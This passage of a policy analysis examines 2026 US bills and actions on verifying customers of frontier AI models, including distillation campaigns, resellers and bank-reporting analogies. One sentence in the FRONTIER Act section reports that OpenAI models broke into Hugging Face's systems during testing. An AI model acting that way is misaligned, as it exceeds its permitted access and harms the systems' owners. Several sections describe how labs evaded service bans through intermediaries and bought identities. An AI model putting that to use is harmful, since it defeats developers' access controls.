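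### The June restrictions on Anthropic

Meanwhile, the executive branch had restricted access to particular models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement under export controls, which led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. Access returned on July 1.

Export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act. To require a license under that act for the use of a hosted model, Commerce presumably had to treat either remote use of the model as an export or something in the answers as controlled technology. Either reading is hard to reconcile with the long-standing BIS view that providing a cloud service is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, at least in the House version, would give such a restriction a stronger legal basis.

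The restriction did not order Anthropic to verify anyone's identity, but nationality determined who could keep using the models. If Commerce applied the export statute's definition of a foreign person, which for individuals depends on citizenship or immigration status, a U.S. billing address or IP address would not have shown whether a customer was foreign. Nor would a driver's license, because foreign students and workers can have one.

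Business accounts are even harder, because an American company is not a foreign person but some of the employees using its account may be. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality or rely on the company to keep foreign employees from using the models.

A provider that followed Commerce's 2024 draft cloud rule would still not have known the citizenship of its users in the United States, because the draft counted everyone located there as a US person and so gave the provider no reason to ask. Identity records help a developer comply with a sudden restriction only if they include the fact the restriction depends on, and the developer can't know in advance which fact that will be.

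The June export restriction contrasts with the administration's general policy. In early June, Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing, under which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). That testing concerns what a model can do, whereas the export restriction concerned who the customers were.

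### The FRONTIER Act

The broader AI bills of 2026 mostly concern the behavior of models and developers. Hansen recounts that in July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. No malicious customer was involved, so identity checks would not have prevented the break-in. In *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The same week, a bipartisan group introduced a much longer bill.

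The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a national framework based on risk. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has heavier duties for larger companies:

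- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed independent organization.

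None of these duties includes verifying customers, keeping records about them or reporting foreign use. The bill would require a privately held large developer to disclose its own beneficial owners, meaning everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Banks use a 25 percent threshold when identifying the owners of their customers.

The incident reports would not normally cover distillation. "Critical safety incidents" include unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Collecting a model's answers through false accounts does not give anyone access to the weights. If a customer used a model to build a weapon and caused mass harm, the developer would have to report it. Commerce could issue regulations requiring such reports to include information about the customer, which would help investigators after the harm had occurred.

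Identity checks could still become binding through a developer's own promises. A large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" a safety framework, and breaking the rules on frameworks could cost up to $1 million per day. If a developer promised in its framework to verify the identity of anyone using a model's most dangerous biological capabilities, it would have to do so. It could later drop the promise, but if the change was significant, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days. The requirement to comply might therefore discourage some companies from making the promise.

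The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict access by emergency order after determining that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, broadly meaning that it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The order could apply to "categories of persons" or particular channels of access, and could depend on whether the developer had put specified safeguards in place. The Secretary could therefore suspend API access for customers whose identities a developer had not verified. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals possible. Penalties for violations could reach $10 million per day.

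Such orders would become the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. For an action like the one against Anthropic, the government would then have to give written reasons and let the developer request a hearing within ten days. But this would apply only if imminent catastrophic risk were at least a substantial part of the government's reason, so Commerce could presumably still use export controls to keep a model's abilities from a foreign competitor.

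The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could probably still require developers to verify customers and keep records, because the bill does not list those duties. It is less clear whether they could require developers to report suspicious customers, because the incident reporting category includes events that "bear on the potential" for catastrophic harm.

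The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to the Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

### Other bills on frontier models

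Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before its release. According to King & Spalding, the bill defines frontier models by dangerous capabilities rather than computing power. Providers would also have to enter each model in a public NIST registry. A provider that failed to give the NSA access could be fined at least $100,000 per day, but the NSA could not stop a release or order changes. The registry would identify each model's maker, but none of the duties King & Spalding describes cover the model's users.

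The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25, would require developers to tell Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovery. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes reports on models and incidents, although its headline could suggest reports on suspicious users. A distillation campaign might count as a security breach, depending on how Commerce set the reporting thresholds. The developer would then have to report the event, but not necessarily find out who was behind it.

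Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text. A duty of care might lead some developers to verify customers, since a court could later consider whether they had taken sensible precautions. This would depend on the bill's wording.

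Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two other relevant pending bills. The SCAM Act would require online platforms to adopt procedures for verifying advertisers, which is closer to a know-your-customer (KYC) rule than anything in the FRONTIER Act. The Preventing AI Censorship Act would let citizens sue if a federal employee pressured an AI provider to limit access in a way that violated the First Amendment, which could make informal restrictions riskier for the government.

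The GUARD Act, a child-protection bill introduced in both chambers, is the bill most likely to bring identity checks to ordinary chatbot users. It would require age verification for users of AI chatbots, according to Steptoe. To find out who is a minor, a company has to check adults too, perhaps by asking for a government ID, so many of the privacy objections to the cloud rule apply. But a 40-year-old running a proxy network in Singapore would pass the age check, and the company would not need to learn his nationality, his employer or who was paying him. The company could also delete his ID after confirming his age, though an investigator tracing a distillation campaign would want it kept. Because the bill covers chatbots, it might not apply to a developer's API customers.

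### The measures compared

A dash in the table means the published summaries of a proposal mention no penalty. The GUARD Act is the only proposal with a general duty to check something about each user.

| Measure | Main duty | Who bears it | Trigger | Penalty | Last recorded status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Investigate and list attackers; refuse sanctioned companies | Federal agencies; Americans dealing with sanctioned companies | An extraction attack, then a decision to impose sanctions | IEEPA penalties for violating sanctions | Approved by a House committee in April; not law in mid-November |
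| NSTM-4 | Share information and develop best practices | Federal agencies | Large-scale foreign distillation | None | Issued April 23 |
| June export restriction | Get a license before serving foreign persons | Anthropic | Foreign use of its two most advanced models | Export-control penalties | Access returned July 1 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Write voluntary standards | NIST | Distillation by entities from four countries | – | Announced in October |
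| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow safety plans; report incidents; obey emergency orders | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Over 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Up to $1 million per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order | In House committees in September |
| Secure AI Act | Give the NSA access; register models | Providers of models with dangerous capabilities | 21 days before release | At least $100,000 per day | Introduced in July |
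| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report dangerous capabilities, breaches and incidents | Developers of models that Commerce selects | Discovery, with a seven-day deadline | – | Introduced in June |
| Senate draft | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risk | Government could block a release | No published text in mid-September |
| GUARD Act | Verify users' ages | Chatbot providers | Use of a chatbot | – | Introduced; no further action by August |

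Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's proposals were unlikely to pass in their existing form by then. Congress might also pass H.R. 8283 by adding it to the annual defense authorization bill, along with other export-control bills from the same committee.

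## 2026: whether a mandate could be enforced

The copying campaigns disclosed in February 2026 are a good test case for an identity mandate. Anthropic already refused to serve the laboratories behind the campaigns, but the laboratories gained access through intermediaries. A mandate would have to work against the same intermediaries, many of them outside the United States.

### Five routes to the same model

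CNAS divides the clues about a customer into four groups: what the prompts ask for, the identity details on the account, the network the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. If an engineer at a laboratory in Shenzhen wants to use Claude, how he gets access determines which companies see these clues.

If a user opens an account with Anthropic, the company sees nearly everything the user does with it. A duty to verify the user's identity would be easiest to enforce in this case, because the developer is American, holds the records and can close the account.

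If he uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, his requests go to Amazon. Anthropic may learn little or nothing about him, since Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts or answers with the companies that make the models. CNAS points out that cloud companies also have less reason to look for copying, because their business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead. They also host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the laboratories Anthropic accused.

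The engineer might instead use a commercial routing service such as OpenRouter, which gives developers one API for many companies' models. Most customers use these services for convenience or price. But a routing service can forward requests under its own credentials, so Anthropic sees the service and not the engineer. It can also spread his requests over several companies, so that none of them sees the full volume. The service has records that would identify him but has no duty to share them.

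With a self-hosted router, the engineer runs similar software himself, so there is no intermediary company to regulate or ask for records. CNAS concludes that regulators can't control the software either, because anyone can set up another copy. But the router doesn't by itself hide whose account it uses. If the engineer signed up in his own name, an identity check by Anthropic would work as well as it would without the router.

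A mandate would be hardest to enforce against unauthorized resellers, which CNAS calls "transfer stations." They sell access through accounts in other people's names. Some can see who their customers are, but their business is to hide their customers' identities. Anthropic still sees the prompts, mixed with ordinary questions from other customers.

The proposals and US law reach these parties to different degrees:

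| Party | Most relevant proposal | Reach of US law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Atlantic Council: corporate customers disclose their owners | Direct, if the company is American |
| Cloud host | Commerce draft of 2024, if the account also gives access to rented servers | Direct, if the company is American |
| Commercial routing service | Atlantic Council: the same disclosure duty for resellers; CNAS: Entity List for foreign services that lack adequate checks and carry copying traffic | Direct for an American service; mainly through American suppliers for a foreign one |
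| Self-hosted router | None; any duty falls on the developer or cloud host | No separate company to regulate |
| Unauthorized reseller | H.R. 8283: a public list and possible sanctions | Mostly through American suppliers and foreign governments |

CNAS identifies Hong Kong and Singapore as likely hubs for unauthorized resellers, but the IEEPA order it proposes would bind only US persons and people in US territory. CNAS expects the Remote Access Security Act to cover remote use of US-controlled hardware anywhere. That would include the use of American chips in a Singapore data center, though a court might not agree that sending a request to a model counts as accessing the hardware.

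Supervising foreign resellers through their American suppliers, as in the 2024 draft, works only if the suppliers know which customers are resellers, and unauthorized resellers hide this.

### Why a heavy-use trigger could miss most accounts

Some proposals spare small customers by requiring checks only above a threshold. The laboratories used the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February for 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. If a law had required an identity check once an account reached 10,000 exchanges, at most 1,600 of those accounts would have needed one, and at least 93 percent would have gone unchecked.

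The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June gives a similar result. It involved nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts, an average of about 1,160 per account. At most 2,900 accounts could have reached the trigger, so at least 88 percent stayed below it.

A trigger that missed most of the accounts would still have disrupted the campaign if the few it caught did most of the copying. Anthropic has not published how the exchanges were distributed across accounts, but wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. That is an average of between 3,400 and 17,000 per account, so the trigger might have caught a good part of Moonshot's campaign. The remaining accounts averaged only about 550. Requests from resellers' other customers could also have pushed some accounts over the threshold, if Anthropic left those requests out of its count.

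A law could avoid the problem by counting linked accounts together, much as banks add up a customer's cash transactions over a day. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. Counted as one customer, they would have passed a threshold of 10,000 exchanges fifteen times over. But a provider has to discover that accounts are linked before it can count them together, and by then it probably has enough evidence to close them without verifying anyone's identity.

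### What 24,000 identities might cost

If the law had required a check on every account, the laboratories would have needed 24,000 identities that could pass. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a black market in iris scans for Worldcoin, a project that uses them to verify people, where scans sold for under $30. The table uses $30 as its lowest price. All three of its prices are assumptions, and a verified account with an AI developer could cost more or less than any of them.

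| Assumed price per identity | 24,000 accounts | Per exchange | If each account needs replacing once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $720,000 | 4.5 cents | $1.44 million |
| $300 | $7.2 million | 45 cents | $14.4 million |
| $1,000 | $24 million | $1.50 | $48 million |

If each check cost $30, the total of $720,000 would be only a nuisance to a well-funded laboratory. Training runs can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and $720,000 is less than 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million run. If each check cost $1,000, a laboratory would have good reason to look for another method, especially if the provider kept closing its accounts.

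The laboratories could save money by using fewer accounts. At 10,000 exchanges per account, they would need 1,600 identities, which would cost $48,000 at $30 each. But each account would then be 15 times as busy as the average one in Anthropic's report, and easier to notice. Identity checks make it expensive to use many accounts, so they work better alongside monitoring, which makes it risky to use a few busy ones.

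None of this would deter someone who wants a model's help with a weapon, because that person needs only one identity, and the most expensive one in the table costs $1,000.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. In May, Qian reported that resellers in China were still offering Anthropic's models for as little as 10 percent of the official price. This is a weak test of a mandate, because Anthropic didn't check everyone and the resellers could have been using older accounts.

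Customers paying the low prices also may not have been getting Claude. Qian cites an audit of 17 resale services by researchers in Germany, who found that many secretly substituted other models. What was sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with about 84 percent for the model on the official API. A laboratory that trains its model on answers bought this way may be using the output of a weaker model than the one it paid for.

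Resellers can also keep the prompts and answers that pass through their systems. According to Qian, Chinese developers say that some resellers sell these records as training data, though she could not establish how common this is. A laboratory that bought the records would not need an account with the model's developer, so identity checks on account holders would not reveal that it had obtained the answers.

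### Millions of bank reports

Banking offers far more evidence on how such duties work over time. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports that fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

Bank Secrecy Act reports seldom start a case at the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation division, but they are usually on file when investigators look. Only 11.7 percent of the investigations the division opened in fiscal 2025 originated from a report, but 88.6 percent of its new cases had at least one report associated with the main suspect. The IRS searched the reports in 94 percent of its cases, and its criminal investigation chief called them "often the first signal that something isn't right" (IRS, 2026). The 11.7 percent figure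 suggests that they are only sometimes the first signal.

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that the reporting system doesn't work. His estimate of 275 investigations covers only the IRS and is based on the average from earlier years. It also seems to count only cases that began with a suspicious-activity report. Adding cases that began with the other types of reports in his 28.7 million would raise the estimate to about 308. Even so, banks and other businesses filed roughly 17,000 suspicious-activity reports for every IRS investigation that began with one.

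Anthony's broader objection is more persuasive. If most reports become useful only after the police suspect someone, the police could get a warrant for that person's records instead, and banks would not have to report millions of customers in advance. FinCEN says the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports in fiscal 2025, but it does not estimate how many of them the FBI would have caught without the reports.

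About nine in ten of the officials who answered FinCEN's survey said the data helped them find new leads, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies usually didn't track how useful banks' reports were, so FinCEN couldn't tell banks which ones had helped.

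The Treasury set the threshold for cash reports at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and that adjusting the threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent a year since 2014. Law enforcement looked at only a small percentage of the reports. A fixed threshold for AI, whether measured in exchanges, spending or computing power, could go out of date much faster, so Congress would do better to let an agency revise it.

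For AI, this evidence supports requiring companies to keep good records more than requiring them to send the government large numbers of reports. In banking, law enforcement agencies can already use such records by asking thousands of financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for people suspected of money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025, the agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. Under a similar procedure for AI, agencies could ask developers, cloud hosts and routing services about a suspected reseller, and might uncover a campaign that no single company could see. This would work only if the names in the records were real, or if the same false name appeared more than once.

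In fiscal 2025, victims reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN rapid-response program, and its partners froze about half of it before the thieves could move it. Reporting misuse of AI models would not have this advantage of financial reporting, because a developer can close an account but can't recover the answers that a laboratory has already copied.

### Hired account holders and shell companies

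Criminals get around banks' identity checks by using other people's identities. The Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) describes "money mules," who receive and pass on criminal funds for someone else. Some think they are doing an ordinary job or helping a romantic partner. Mules usually use their own names and accounts, so an identity check would confirm who they are but not who is directing them.

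Other mules know what they are doing and may use false or stolen identities. Some who work for Chinese money-laundering networks run dozens of accounts at several banks and may not try to keep the banks from closing them. The networks that Anthropic described operate in much the same way, replacing each banned account with a new one. According to CNAS, one reseller lists the cost of bans as an ordinary business expense.

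Shell companies, which have no physical presence and few or no employees, can hide their real owners when a mule or other stand-in owns them on paper. The Department of the Treasury still considers banks generally good at spotting money laundering through shell companies, and says their reports help investigators unravel the schemes. Owners of foreign shell companies are harder to trace because official requests to another government can take years, and that country's privacy law may prohibit disclosing who the owners are.

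Investigators also have less information about American companies than Congress intended. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to a new federal registry. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) estimates that the exemption covers more than 99 percent of the entities that previously had to report. If a Chinese laboratory's Delaware subsidiary lied to a developer about its owners, investigators would probably find nothing in the registry to contradict it. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to address the gap, but the Treasury disagreed.

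Banks can still catch a money mule who has genuine documents when the transactions don't fit the customer. AI developers can likewise look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts point to an attempt to copy the model, whoever holds the accounts. Banking experience therefore suggests that a passport check at sign-up would do little without continued monitoring.

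### Models that anyone can download

A person who can't pass an identity check could download an open-weight model and run it without an account. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in overall capability since January 2026.

The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. Epoch AI and AISI test models differently, so their figures don't show whether the gap has changed since GLM-5.2.

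On these measures, checks on frontier models would keep a given capability from unverified users for roughly four to seven months. After that, a hacker could get a similar capability without verifying their identity. The older capabilities can already do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

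Supporters can reply that a half-year delay is useful because software companies could use the newest models to find and fix flaws before hackers had equally good tools. The gap in capability can also be substantial. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's July model performed "significantly below" the newest models with strong hacking skills. But the delay helps only if defenders use it, and it doesn't justify checking the identities of customers who use older or weaker models that have open equivalents.

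Identity checks on people who rent servers could cover some users of open models, since the largest open models need more computing power than most people own. These checks would only delay unverified access to a given level of capability. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

The open-weight objection is weaker against checks meant to stop rival laboratories, because a laboratory trying to reach the frontier has less to learn from models that are months behind it. However, CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's capabilities, others can freely distill from that developer's model. A mandate that stopped two laboratories out of three might therefore protect little.

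### The supporters' replies

Supporters of identity checks and related measures can argue that checks would make copying harder, help identify those responsible, make prosecution easier and, if extended to resellers, close some of the ways around them, even if they didn't stop every copier. The evidence is stronger for some of these arguments than for others.

Checks would almost certainly raise costs, but probably not enough to deter a large laboratory without other measures. IAPS argues that the laboratories knowingly broke the developers' rules because the expected cost was trivial compared with the value of what they took. It concludes that detection is unlikely to change their behavior without credible penalties. Checks might be more effective against small resellers and casual users, who have less money to replace accounts.

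The case for better attribution is stronger, and banking evidence supports this benefit more than any other. The 2026 campaigns are weaker evidence, because Anthropic attributed them without verified identities and even matched some request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. Verification might have added only the name of a hired account holder. But even that person can lead investigators to whoever did the hiring, and the IRS figures suggest that identity records are often useful once an investigation has begun.

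Prosecutors can use laws other than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to CNAS, using false credentials to reach an American model may be wire fraud, and payments connected with such crimes could be money laundering. Identity records could strengthen these cases too, but the defendant may be out of reach. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its hosted OpenAI models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The case shows that a company can identify people behind such a service, but it was a civil suit, not a prosecution. There is little evidence yet that identity checks would lead to many convictions abroad, though they could help against account holders and organizers in the United States.

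Extending duties to resellers would fix a weakness in a mandate limited to developers. A routing service can know who its customers are when the developer doesn't, and an American service would have to obey an American law. Foreign services depend on continued access to American models, so developers could require them to run similar checks. This argument is well supported for resellers that operate openly.

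Enforcement is much weaker against companies that hide. The Atlantic Council recommends working with allied governments and tracking the executives and owners of restricted companies as they move to new ones. This is meant to keep the companies from escaping controls through new subsidiaries, as spyware companies have. CNAS wants American officials to seek help from authorities where resellers operate, and FinCEN to warn banks about the resellers' finances. The warning could be useful even without a new identity mandate for AI, because resellers need to move money and banks already have to identify their customers.
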